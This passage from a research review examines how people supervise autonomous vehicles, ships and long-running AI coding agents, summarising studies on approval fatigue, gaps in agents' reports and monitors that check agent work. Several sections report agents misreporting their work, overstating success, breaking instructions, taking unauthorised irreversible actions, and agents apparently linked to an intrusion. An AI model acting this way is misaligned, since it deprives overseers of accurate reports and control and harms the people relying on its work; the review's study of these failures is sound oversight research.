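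The experiment also did not reproduce the communication gaps of a real mission. MIRIAM drew on a database that held every event and status update up to that point in the simulation. At sea, it would have only the updates that had arrived. "The vehicle has completed 20% of the survey" might be 40 minutes old, and an answer that omitted the time of the last contact would make it look current.

Some participants wanted explanations as well as facts. One complained that MIRIAM could report a general electric fault but couldn't explain what that meant. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of MIRIAM that could also answer questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiraling up?" An expert watched recorded missions and explained the vehicles' behavior, and the researchers turned these explanations into a decision tree. MIRIAM compared the tree with the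 available mission data and rated its confidence in each possible reason as high, medium or low. A vehicle might be rising to get a GPS position, for example, or moving to a safe depth.

Twenty-one underwater-vehicle specialists each watched three videos showing one of three styles of explanation. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the explanations had improved their understanding of how the vehicles worked and what they were doing.

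| Style of explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| All likely reasons, briefly | 5.86 |
| All likely reasons, in detail | 5.31 |
| Only the likeliest reason, in detail | 5.00 |

The brief list did significantly better than both alternatives. Listing all the reasons may help because, in one video, the likeliest reason changed as more data arrived, so MIRIAM seemed to contradict itself to people who had received only one reason. But by the third video, the group that received only one reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles worked, so the advantage of brief lists may not last.

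These are participants' opinions of their own understanding, with seven people per group. Nobody checked whether they could predict what a vehicle would do next. The participants also rated their prior knowledge above 6 out of 7, and beginners might need the details that experts found unnecessary. A more basic limitation is that the reasons came from an expert's interpretation, not from the vehicle's own software. If a vehicle rose for a reason the expert had never considered, every reason MIRIAM gave would be wrong. The confidence labels help an operator choose among the listed reasons, but they don't show how likely it is that the true reason is missing.

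### Bringing an operator into a ship's situation

A ship on the surface can usually stay in contact with the shore, but its operator may be looking after several others. MUNIN, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2015, designed a shore center for about 100 unmanned ships. According to *Remote Monitoring of Autonomous Ships* (Porathe, 2022), the plan was for each operator to supervise about six ships in open ocean with little traffic, spending ten minutes an hour virtually on board each one.

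Monitoring six ships fills the operator's whole hour, and Porathe, a design researcher who worked on MUNIN, now jokingly suggests five ships and a coffee break. Even five would keep the operator busy 83% of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite 70% as the level above which performance gets worse. Porathe stresses that the right number depends on traffic, weather, the ships' condition and the operator's experience.

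The visits would keep operators informed while nothing happened, but Porathe expects more difficulty when an alarm comes from a ship that has needed no help for a long time. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, he warns that operators who rarely intervene may also lose their skills and their "ship sense". Zhang and Xu (2025) reviewed 100 studies on autonomous ships and found that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

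Porathe proposes the Quickly Getting into the Loop Display, a standard screen that appears when a ship needs attention. In his example of a possible collision, another vessel is approaching from the left and should give way under the collision rules, but it has shown no sign of doing so. An icon at the top left shows the kind of problem and the other ship's type, size and angle. A clock beside it counts down the 36 seconds left before the automation acts. Another symbol shows visibility, wind and current. Text describes the problem, the rule that applies and the automation's planned maneuver, which the operator can order immediately. The screen also includes a map or camera view.

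The fixed layout lets operators learn in training where to look, and the countdown shows how long they have to decide. The ship will act even if the operator doesn't respond or the link fails. This is sensible when waiting would cause a collision, but an automatic action can also cause an emergency. Porathe cites the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, whose engines shut down automatically in a storm off Norway in 2019. The ship's rolling had moved the oil in tanks that were less than half full, and the engines' protection system responded to the loss of oil. The ship stopped one boat length from the rocks with more than 1,300 people on board. Porathe argues the crew should perhaps have been able to keep the engines running and risk ruining them.

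A more serious limitation, which Porathe acknowledges, is that the display appears only if the automation detects a problem. On the *Royal Majesty* it would have stayed hidden for 33 hours, and if some other event had triggered it, its map would have shown the ship in the wrong place.

For brief losses of contact, *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* proposes running an up-to-date copy of the ship's AI system in the control center. The copy would carry on from the last data received, estimating the ship's state by a form of dead reckoning. The estimate would be useful for a short time, but it would not include a fault or a fishing boat that appeared after the link failed. The operator would need a prominent notice that the display had switched to an estimate, and the time of the last real data.

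Porathe's 2022 paper presents an early sketch, with testing left for later. More recent work at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, where he is based, has tested a different kind of workstation. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes Prometheus, which researchers presented in 2025 after seven rounds of design, with operator feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements. It began as a single screen in a van and became a cockpit with a 225-degree display, directional sound and controls that provide physical feedback. Prometheus aims to make a remote operator feel connected to one vessel. Orienting an operator who has been occupied with five others is a different problem, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a summary screen would work.

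### What operators know, what they can check and how long they have

| | Mars rover | Underwater vehicle | Remotely supervised ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | The day's activities, their priorities and expected energy use | The objectives and a provisional track | The route, but not what other vessels will do |
| Available for checking | Photographs and measurements in the next transmission | GPS positions at the surface, and stored data after recovery | Radar, cameras and a second position receiver, at almost any time |
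| Time to act | Usually until the next plan | Until the next contact or recovery | From seconds to hours |

The rover team goes longest without contact, yet it may have the smallest gap in understanding of the three, because it wrote the plan and has hours to investigate any difference between prediction and result. That team can use a full explanation of why the rover skipped a panorama. A ship's operator with 36 seconds to prevent a collision has no time to read one, and needs a display that shows only the essential facts and a safe default in case the operator responds too slowly. The operator of an underwater vehicle may have plenty of time to think but no way to send a command, so an explanation is mainly useful for deciding what to do at the next contact.

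More contact cannot replace an independent check. An underwater vehicle that surfaces for a GPS position can correct hours of accumulated error with one reading. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers took readings every hour without an independent check and corrected nothing. The coding agent that rebuilt delta also lacked an independent check, because it had no access to the hidden tests.

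## How people supervise long-running AI agents

People who supervise AI agents mostly make up their own routines, unlike Perseverance's team, which checks on the rover when data arrive, or a ship's officers, who stand fixed watches. The largest data sets on those routines come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents and often use their own models to classify the sessions. The two companies' usage figures below are all self-reported, and both companies benefit if agents look ready to work alone.

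### How long agents work between human inputs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic timed each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

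This seems inconsistent with the interviews by Suh and colleagues, in which most researchers put the upper end of their typical runs at four to eight hours. Part of the difference is that Anthropic counted everyone who used Claude Code interactively, including beginners. It also counted every turn equally, regardless of length. If someone gives an agent 100 jobs of 45 seconds and one job of eight hours, the median turn is 45 seconds, but the eight-hour job takes up 86% of the agent's working time.

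OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Even if researchers did nothing but supervise, they could give each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention.

OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. These are again human hours, not the agents' running time. The figure counts any intervention, from a short hint to a rescue, and some of the tasks might have succeeded without it. Still, an operator who leaves such a task unattended overnight isn't there to give the kind of help that most of the successful ones received.

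### Approving, interrupting and redirecting

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving individual actions and start monitoring the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

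The interruption figures are weaker evidence of monitoring than they look. A long turn gives the user more time to interrupt, and people who approve everything automatically probably have longer turns. If experienced users' turns last twice as long as beginners' turns, then experienced users who interrupt 9% of turns interrupt slightly less often per hour of agent work than beginners who interrupt 5%. Anthropic also points out that beginners have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action when the agent asks.

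Users seem to make most corrections after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues analyzed about 6,000 sessions and found that users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41% of turns (cited in Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*).

Agents also stop on their own, and on complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of the cases where it stopped itself. Such questions keep the operator's understanding current, but only on matters the agent treats as uncertain. The overnight research agent would not have asked about its scoring threshold if it took the threshold for granted.

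Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate is some evidence that employees weren't intervening less because they were paying less attention, although Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. The developers set limits in advance, planned the task with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had broken their work into small pieces that agents finished quickly. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable, and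 one developer had given up on this and instead restarted the agent with a better prompt.

People who delegate larger pieces of work may want a level of oversight between constant watching and a final review. In *Hedwig*'s (2026) survey of 21 experienced users, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

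### What approval catches

Requiring operators to approve every action does not reliably keep them informed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

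Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. The drop fits the idea that repeated approval wears people down, but testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic's automatic checker, which the company was promoting as the replacement for manual approval, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People refused just six of the 116 that the checker let through, so adding human approval to every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But the commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous, and a decision to drop four model families would be much easier to approve without thinking.

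### What 20,574 sessions show about who notices problems

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Some came from chat histories developers had made public, and others from developers who had agreed to public logging. A language model read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93%.

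Another pass sorted the episodes by type. An episode could belong to more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Problem | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | Turning a small database change into a full migration | 38% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | Building an endless scroll instead of separate pages | 27% |
| Misreporting its own work | Claiming that a failed upload had succeeded | 23% |
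| Writing faulty code | Breaking a feature that used to work | 18% |
| Misdiagnosing the project | Blaming stored data for a fault in one file | 12% |
| Going beyond the request | Changing code when the developer had asked a question | 10% |
| Running commands incorrectly | Testing the wrong target | 3% |

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was that the developer spent extra effort and trusted the agent less. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly because the agent did something it wasn't authorized to do, such as finalizing a release without confirmation.

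Problems became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. These two problems mislead an absent operator most, because the operator still believes that a constraint is being followed or that work is finished. Broken instructions were also more common in command-line tools, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks, than in code editors (49% of episodes versus 32%).

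The study's best-known figure is that 91.49% of resolutions required the developer to push back. This figure covers only the 1,504 episodes, 9.33% of the total, in which the conversation showed how the problem was resolved. More importantly, Tang and colleagues defined an episode by the developer's correction or objection. The sample therefore generally leaves out bugs that the agent fixed before the developer reacted, which needed no supervision, and bugs that nobody noticed, which supervision failed to catch. So the figure can't show what share of all problems developers discovered themselves.

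Researchers would need an independent list of everything that went wrong in a set of sessions to measure how often users have to discover problems themselves. They could then count how many problems the agent reported, how many the user found and how many fell into neither group. The sessions studied were also mostly short, with a median of three to five user messages per session for the most common tools, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an operator returns after a night away.

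### Nine days to find out

The dates of serious incidents are more certain. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. Nearly all the time between the start of the intrusion and the shutdown had passed before the company knew that its agents were involved. A faster way to stop agents would therefore have made little difference, but a daily check able to link the agents to the intrusion could have shortened the delay by more than a week. This incident became public because it was serious, and one such case doesn't show how long discovery usually takes.

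### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and they keep asking for permission, so people approve requests without much thought. As people do less of the underlying work, they also lose the expertise that helps them recognize mistakes.

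The three researchers add that if developers use approval as a sign of success when training a model, they reward the confident summaries and simplified plans that tired users easily approve. Later versions could then be harder to supervise.

Some parts of this argument have more direct support than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about repeated approval, at least within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about loss of skill largely on studies of other uses of AI, including an observational study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI assistance and a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither group was supervising an agent through a long task.

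*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but reduced their understanding of the code. When the participants later had to extend the program without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. They knew less about that particular program, but the experiment doesn't show that they had become worse programmers.

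Mitchell and colleagues also draw on interviews with developers by Dhanorkar, Passi and colleagues. The developers said they had only a superficial understanding of code they hadn't written, and that even small changes to it took them a long time. But the researchers interviewed each developer only once, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's ability to supervise had declined. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential one, and they report no case of a model becoming harder to supervise in this way.

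People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues rightly reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize and track. They also predict that people won't catch up because agents are improving too quickly. Anthropic's data show that people change how they supervise over a few hundred sessions, but don't show whether they get better at it.

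There is good evidence that current agents are hard to supervise, but it doesn't yet establish that supervising them for months makes a person worse at it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the operator catches them, a method airports use to test luggage screeners. Planting comparable errors for the same operators in their first month and their twelfth would measure any decline directly. The test would be stronger if a second group did the same work without agents.

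### Reviewing outcomes instead of steps

People who can't follow every step could judge the result instead, but that can also take a lot of time. One practitioner quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* said that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines would take a 40-hour week.

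Users can also follow every step without seeing where the steps lead. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves 47 operations, each of them reasonable, with no sign of their combined effect. Huang wants users to approve the intended end state first, and systems to check whether the accumulated actions are still leading to it. People do seem to engage more with plans than with individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, although some may reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong.

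Anthropic likewise opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that what matters is being able to intervene when necessary. It has a commercial interest in this view, but studies of people reading agents' steps give the view some support. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), participants found basic records of the agent's actions cumbersome to check, and an interface meant to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

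Mitchell and colleagues reject reviewing outputs alone, because some errors don't show in the output and some actions are hard or impossible to undo. The disagreement depends largely on whether the operator can test the result independently of the agent. Software can often be tested this way, so it is unusually well suited to output review. But some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and agents can write or modify the tests themselves. Tests can also cover too little, as the supplied examples did in the run that rebuilt delta.

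Reviewing an agent's work at the end of a run is too late to prevent irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API are irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). If these were spread evenly, a run of 500 actions would still contain four. Huang describes how Amazon's coding tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, they would make few requests, and operators might read them.

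Huang also cites a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified automatically. That would rule out much of the work people now leave running overnight. For example, when an agent investigates why chain-of-thought prompting helps on some benchmarks and not others, nobody has a correct answer to check against, and a conclusion distorted by the scoring threshold would look as finished as a sound one. For such work, the operator has to review the few choices that shaped the result. The operator could do this at a milestone check-in, but someone must first pick those choices out of the record, and at present that is usually the agent writing the report.

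## What agents' reports leave out

An operator who comes back to a finished run usually starts with the report the agent wrote. Researchers at Tencent developed CTXGAP to measure how much such reports convey. Using it in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, they found that language models recovered far more information from the full execution record than from the reports alone.

### How CTXGAP works

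The agents worked on 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check each repair. Each agent received four instructions in turn: investigate the fault without changing any code, implement a fix, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. The researchers saved the record and the reports at four checkpoints per task, one after each instruction.

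At each checkpoint, the language model HY4-preview extracted facts from the record, such as a failed command, a decision or a remaining risk. It rated their importance from 1 (trivial) to 3 (could change what the user tells the agent to do), and the researchers dropped the facts rated 1. The model then turned a sample of the rest into probes with reference answers. If a checkpoint had 20 eligible facts about failures and five became probes, each of the five counted four times in the score.

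The same model, now without the reference answers, answered every probe three times from each source. A right answer scored 1, a partly right answer 0.5, and a wrong answer or "unknown" 0. The researchers discarded 56 of the 4,855 probes, leaving 4,799, because the model either failed even with the full record or could answer fully from the task description alone.

| What the reader had | Score |
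|---|---|
| The agent's reports so far, with the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| The terminal history, as it appears on screen | 73.6% |
| The full record without the agent's reasoning | 89.0% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The terminal history was about four times as long as the reports but closed only about half the gap, partly because the terminal shortens long outputs. Adding the agent's private reasoning to the rest of the record raised the score by only 3.7 points, so most of what the reports left out was in ordinary commands, outputs and messages.

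The researchers also copied each agent's session at a checkpoint and asked the copy the probe questions, so that the questions could not influence the run. The agents scored 93.6%, so they could supply most of the missing facts, but only if someone already knew what to ask.

The reports were not much more informative when the agents succeeded. Hidden tests confirmed that 30 of the 37 agents had fixed the fault. At the last checkpoint of those 30 runs, readers scored 57.1% with the reports and 91.9% with the record, even though the agents had just been explicitly told to assess the remaining risk.

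To check whether the missing facts would matter to an operator, the researchers had two models separately judge whether each of 200 probes was relevant to a supervisor's decisions. Among the 125 that both judged relevant, the gap was 36.1 points, so irrelevant facts do not explain most of the overall gap. This figure comes closest to measuring the gap in what an operator needs to know, although no operator helped choose the probes.

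### A password change that causes a server error

One of the tasks involved Django, a framework for building websites. Django stores a code with each login session and logs the user out if the code no longer matches their account. The agent's fix made Django call a new method on the site's user class when there is a mismatch. Sites that build on Django's standard class get this method automatically, but a site with its own class may not have it, and then the call fails and the server returns an error.

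The agent had first linked this risk to changes to the site's secret key, then worked out that an ordinary password change could also cause the error. A user who changed their password on a laptop and then opened the site on a phone that was still logged in would get a server error instead of being logged out as before.

This conclusion was in the record, but the agent's reports did not convey it. In one probe, the reader was asked why the risk was more extensive than the agent had first believed. It answered correctly all three times when given the record, but when given the reports it answered wrongly once and "unknown" twice. An operator deciding whether to release the fix would probably want to know that changing a password could trigger the error, but nothing in the reports would have prompted them to ask about it.

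### Why mentioning an event is not enough

Reports often mention an event without giving enough detail about it. Two annotators examined 195 facts that the reader had failed to recover from the reports. With the sample weighted to represent all such facts, they classed 55% and 59%, respectively, as mentioned in too little detail, and 42% and 34% as not mentioned at all. The reader missed a fact that the report covered adequately in only 3% to 4% of cases.

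In another Django run, the agent wrote two scripts to test how Django opens a database. One stood in for psql, the command-line program for PostgreSQL databases, and printed the settings it received. The other opened the database shell with and without a password. The agent's report mentioned a test with a fake psql but did not identify the two scripts or explain what each did, so the reader could not answer a question about them.

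For 99 facts of this kind, the researchers tried two ways of improving the reports. Adding another mention of the event had no detectable effect on the score (a change of −0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1). Adding evidence from the record raised the score by 0.189 compared with adding the mention. The reader already knew that the event had happened, so another mention gave them no new information. A sentence saying that the agent ran the shell with and without a password could help them answer a question about what the test covered.

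The gain of 0.189 is probably an overestimate, because the researchers used the reference answers to choose the evidence. The experiment also did not measure the main benefit of mentioning something in a report, which is that the operator can then ask about it. An operator who reads about a fake psql can ask the agent what the test covered, and agents answered such questions well. Even a vague mention of the password error would have given the operator a reason to ask about it.

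Reports can also improve without getting longer. At 129 checkpoints, a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about their original length, and the score rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model to target particular kinds of missing information made no detectable difference. The original reports scored higher here than in the main measurement, so the gain can't simply be subtracted from the main gap. It is unclear whether an agent would write reports this good during its own run.

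On 30 tasks set aside for testing, appending an ordinary summary raised the score only from 51.2% to 51.8%. A summary aimed at the kinds of fact that reports usually lack raised it to 68.6%, on slightly fewer checkpoints, but that summary was more than three times as long.

### How far to trust the 40-point gap

The readers in CTXGAP were models, not human supervisors, and models can read 25,000 characters of terminal history without tiring. A person with the same reports might do worse, though an experienced developer might fill some gaps by looking at the code. The scores measure the information a report makes available, which may be more than an operator takes in.

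The researchers had a model play the supervisor and write the agent's next instruction. The model changed its instruction 18.9 percentage points more often after receiving a missing fact than after receiving one it could already recover. There was less evidence that the new instructions used the specific fact it had received.

The 37 tasks were not a random sample of the pool of 76 either. They were easier on average, with 11% in the hardest category compared with 25% of the pool. The gap across all 76 tasks was 43.8 points, so the choice of tasks did not create it.

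A more serious concern is that one model, HY4-preview, extracted the facts, wrote the probes, answered them and did much of the grading. It could have favored details that models can easily quote from a log. When the researchers repeated the whole process on the same 37 runs with a DeepSeek model, the gap was 39.8 points, compared with the original 40.7. The gap is therefore not peculiar to HY4-preview, but in both versions a model chose what to ask.

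### One action in eleven

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* covers many more runs but measures their reports more crudely. It uses SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues assembled. SWE-chat contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 agent actions, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, the agent's final message referred to 9.4% of its actions.

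Length explains most of this figure. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The study matched each claim to at most one action, so a report of typical length could cover no more than 7% of a typical session. A model reconstructing the list of actions from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is perfect, but a report that described four of 59 actions flawlessly would score only 0.13. Operators do not want a list of 59 actions, so CTXGAP is better evidence than either of these measures that reports lack useful information.

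More worryingly, in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions. Operators therefore can't use the amount of detail in a report to decide which runs need a closer look.

The study also compared reports with the plans that agents stated beforehand. Agents did not carry out about 28% of the steps they had planned. The further they departed from a plan, the more closely the sequence of actions in the report resembled the plan rather than the record (rank correlation 0.55). Such a report would reinforce an outdated understanding in an operator who had read the plan.

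Some of that correlation comes from how the study defines its measure. A report can match the plan better than it matches the record only if the agent departed from the plan, because an agent that carries out every planned step in order leaves a record containing the entire plan. The comparison also used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing. Reports may well drift back toward abandoned plans, but this correlation is weaker evidence of that than it appears.

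### Omission, vagueness and falsehood

A report can mislead an operator without containing a false statement. The invented sentences below show how the overnight research agent's report might have dealt with its decision to discard partially correct answers.

| What the report says | Problem | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Chain-of-thought prompting did not help on this benchmark." | Omission: the threshold is missing | Nothing, unless they already suspect a problem with scoring |
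| "I adjusted the scoring for consistency." | Vagueness: the change appears without its content | Ask what changed |
| "The scoring rule does not affect the result." (The agent never tested this.) | Unsupported claim, which may happen to be true | Ask for the test |
| "I gave credit for partially correct answers." | Falsehood | Compare the claim with the code |

A reviewer can compare a false or unsupported claim with the record because the claim appears in the report. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the record and ask what the report should have included. Checking every sentence of the report in the first row would not reveal the threshold.

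### False and overstated claims of success

The most direct evidence on inaccurate claims comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work. They found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. These figures depend on the researchers' judgment, since one of them annotated the reports and another verified the annotations.

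Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In most of the rest, it had misreported an observation, given a faulty technical explanation or credited work to the wrong file or version.

In one session, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured that the tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did.

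The agents had usually done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository, so the requested work was still undelivered. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version. A third tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client, in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. An operator who saw the passing tests would have had more reason to believe these claims, although the tests had checked something narrower than the agents reported.

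The true share of overstated success may be lower than 69%, because users discover it by trying the result, whereas few would notice a wrong explanation of why something works. The sample also includes only claims that someone challenged.

Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These users were present to catch the problem. If an agent working unattended wrongly records at midnight that a fix works, it may build on that fix until morning, and correcting the record would not undo the work that followed.

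A model can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 60% of those the researchers had identified, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they used the same model in a detector that checked for each kind of error in turn, it flagged 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. Their scores imply that the test contained about 480 unfaithful claims, of which the model missed about 195 when simply asked and about 63 when used in the detector. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector, so its real performance could be worse.

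Such a detector starts from the claims in a report, so it can't find what the report omits. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to say less. An agent trained this way could pass every check by leaving out whatever it was unsure about.

### Monitors that look for decisions

Finding omissions requires a monitor that reads the work itself and picks out decisions for a person to review. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tests models in this role on AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three sets of 100 cases.

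| Test set | What the researchers did | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Removed requirements from a task document and left the code unchanged | Choices in the code that the document no longer settles |
| SilentSwap | Changed five documented behaviors in the code of each case | The five changes |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off a real coding session just before the user objected to something | The decision the user objected to |

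SpecGAP removes requirements from a document to imitate a user who gives incomplete instructions. A removed requirement might be how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can reverse a ranking of models. The code still implements some rule, but the document no longer states which one the user wanted. SpecGAP removes 484 requirements in all and traces each to the code that implements it.

In SilentSwap, the instructions are complete but the code departs from them. For example, a change might replace exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, so that a score no longer measures what its name suggests. The project's existing tests had to pass both before and after each change, so an operator relying on them would miss it. The researchers also wrote a test for each change that passed without the change and failed with it, which shows that the deviations are real.

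FeedbackTrace uses sessions from SWE-chat. In one example, an agent cleaning up old sessions deleted saved data that the user had asked to keep. The monitor receives the session up to just before the user objects. It must name the decision that most needs the user's confirmation and cite one or two pieces of evidence.

### The behavior graph

The evidence for a decision may be spread over a long record, so the researchers built the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph to bring it together. An ordinary program constructs the graph without using a language model, and a monitor then reads it.

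For a coding session, the program works in four steps:

1. It divides the record into pieces of evidence, each with an identifier. A piece is a paragraph of the agent's text or an action together with its result.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviors. Each behavior combines what the user asked for, what the agent did about it and what the agent said afterward.
3. It groups behaviors that belong to the same task.
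4. It links each task to the next one, and to any earlier task that it explicitly refers to.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old sessions. The agent deletes a folder and, 40 actions later, reports that the cleanup is complete. The request, the deletion and the report are far apart in the raw record, but the graph groups them into one behavior, so the monitor can compare them directly. The monitor also receives the user's earlier tasks, including any instruction to keep the data.

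For code, a behavior consists of a condition, an operation and a result, such as "if the answer is blank, score it as zero and return the total". The program groups behaviors by function and links functions that call each other or pass data. It ranks files by their relevance to the task document, and the monitor chooses which to open. The program then shows the matching functions, and those directly linked to them, beside the relevant passages of the document.

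The graph changes only how the monitor reads the evidence, and the monitor still has to judge what matters. A person can use the identifiers to check each finding against the original record.

### How much the monitors miss

The researchers tested eight models with and without the graph. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, judged whether the monitors had understood the decisions, and the researchers averaged the two models' scores. All the measures below run from 0 to 1.

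- **Unstated choices (SpecGAP).** The judges match the monitor's findings to the removed requirements. The score combines the share of findings that are right with the share of requirements found. A monitor that reports six findings, three of them right, when five requirements are missing scores 0.55.
- **Silent deviations (SilentSwap).** A case earns 1 if the monitor correctly explains all five changes, 0.5 if it explains four and nothing if it explains fewer.
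- **Objections (FeedbackTrace).** A case earns 1 if the monitor names the same decision as the reference answer, 0.5 if it captures part of it and nothing otherwise.
- **Evidence (FeedbackTrace).** This is the share of cases in which the monitor cites at least one of the right pieces of evidence.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the score without the graph and the second is the score with it.

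| Monitor | Unstated choices | Silent deviations | Objections | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
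| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.26 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.37 |

The graph helped all eight monitors find the right evidence, but their average score for identifying the decision behind an objection rose only from 0.42 to 0.47. Even the best monitors cited none of the right evidence in 39% of the FeedbackTrace cases.

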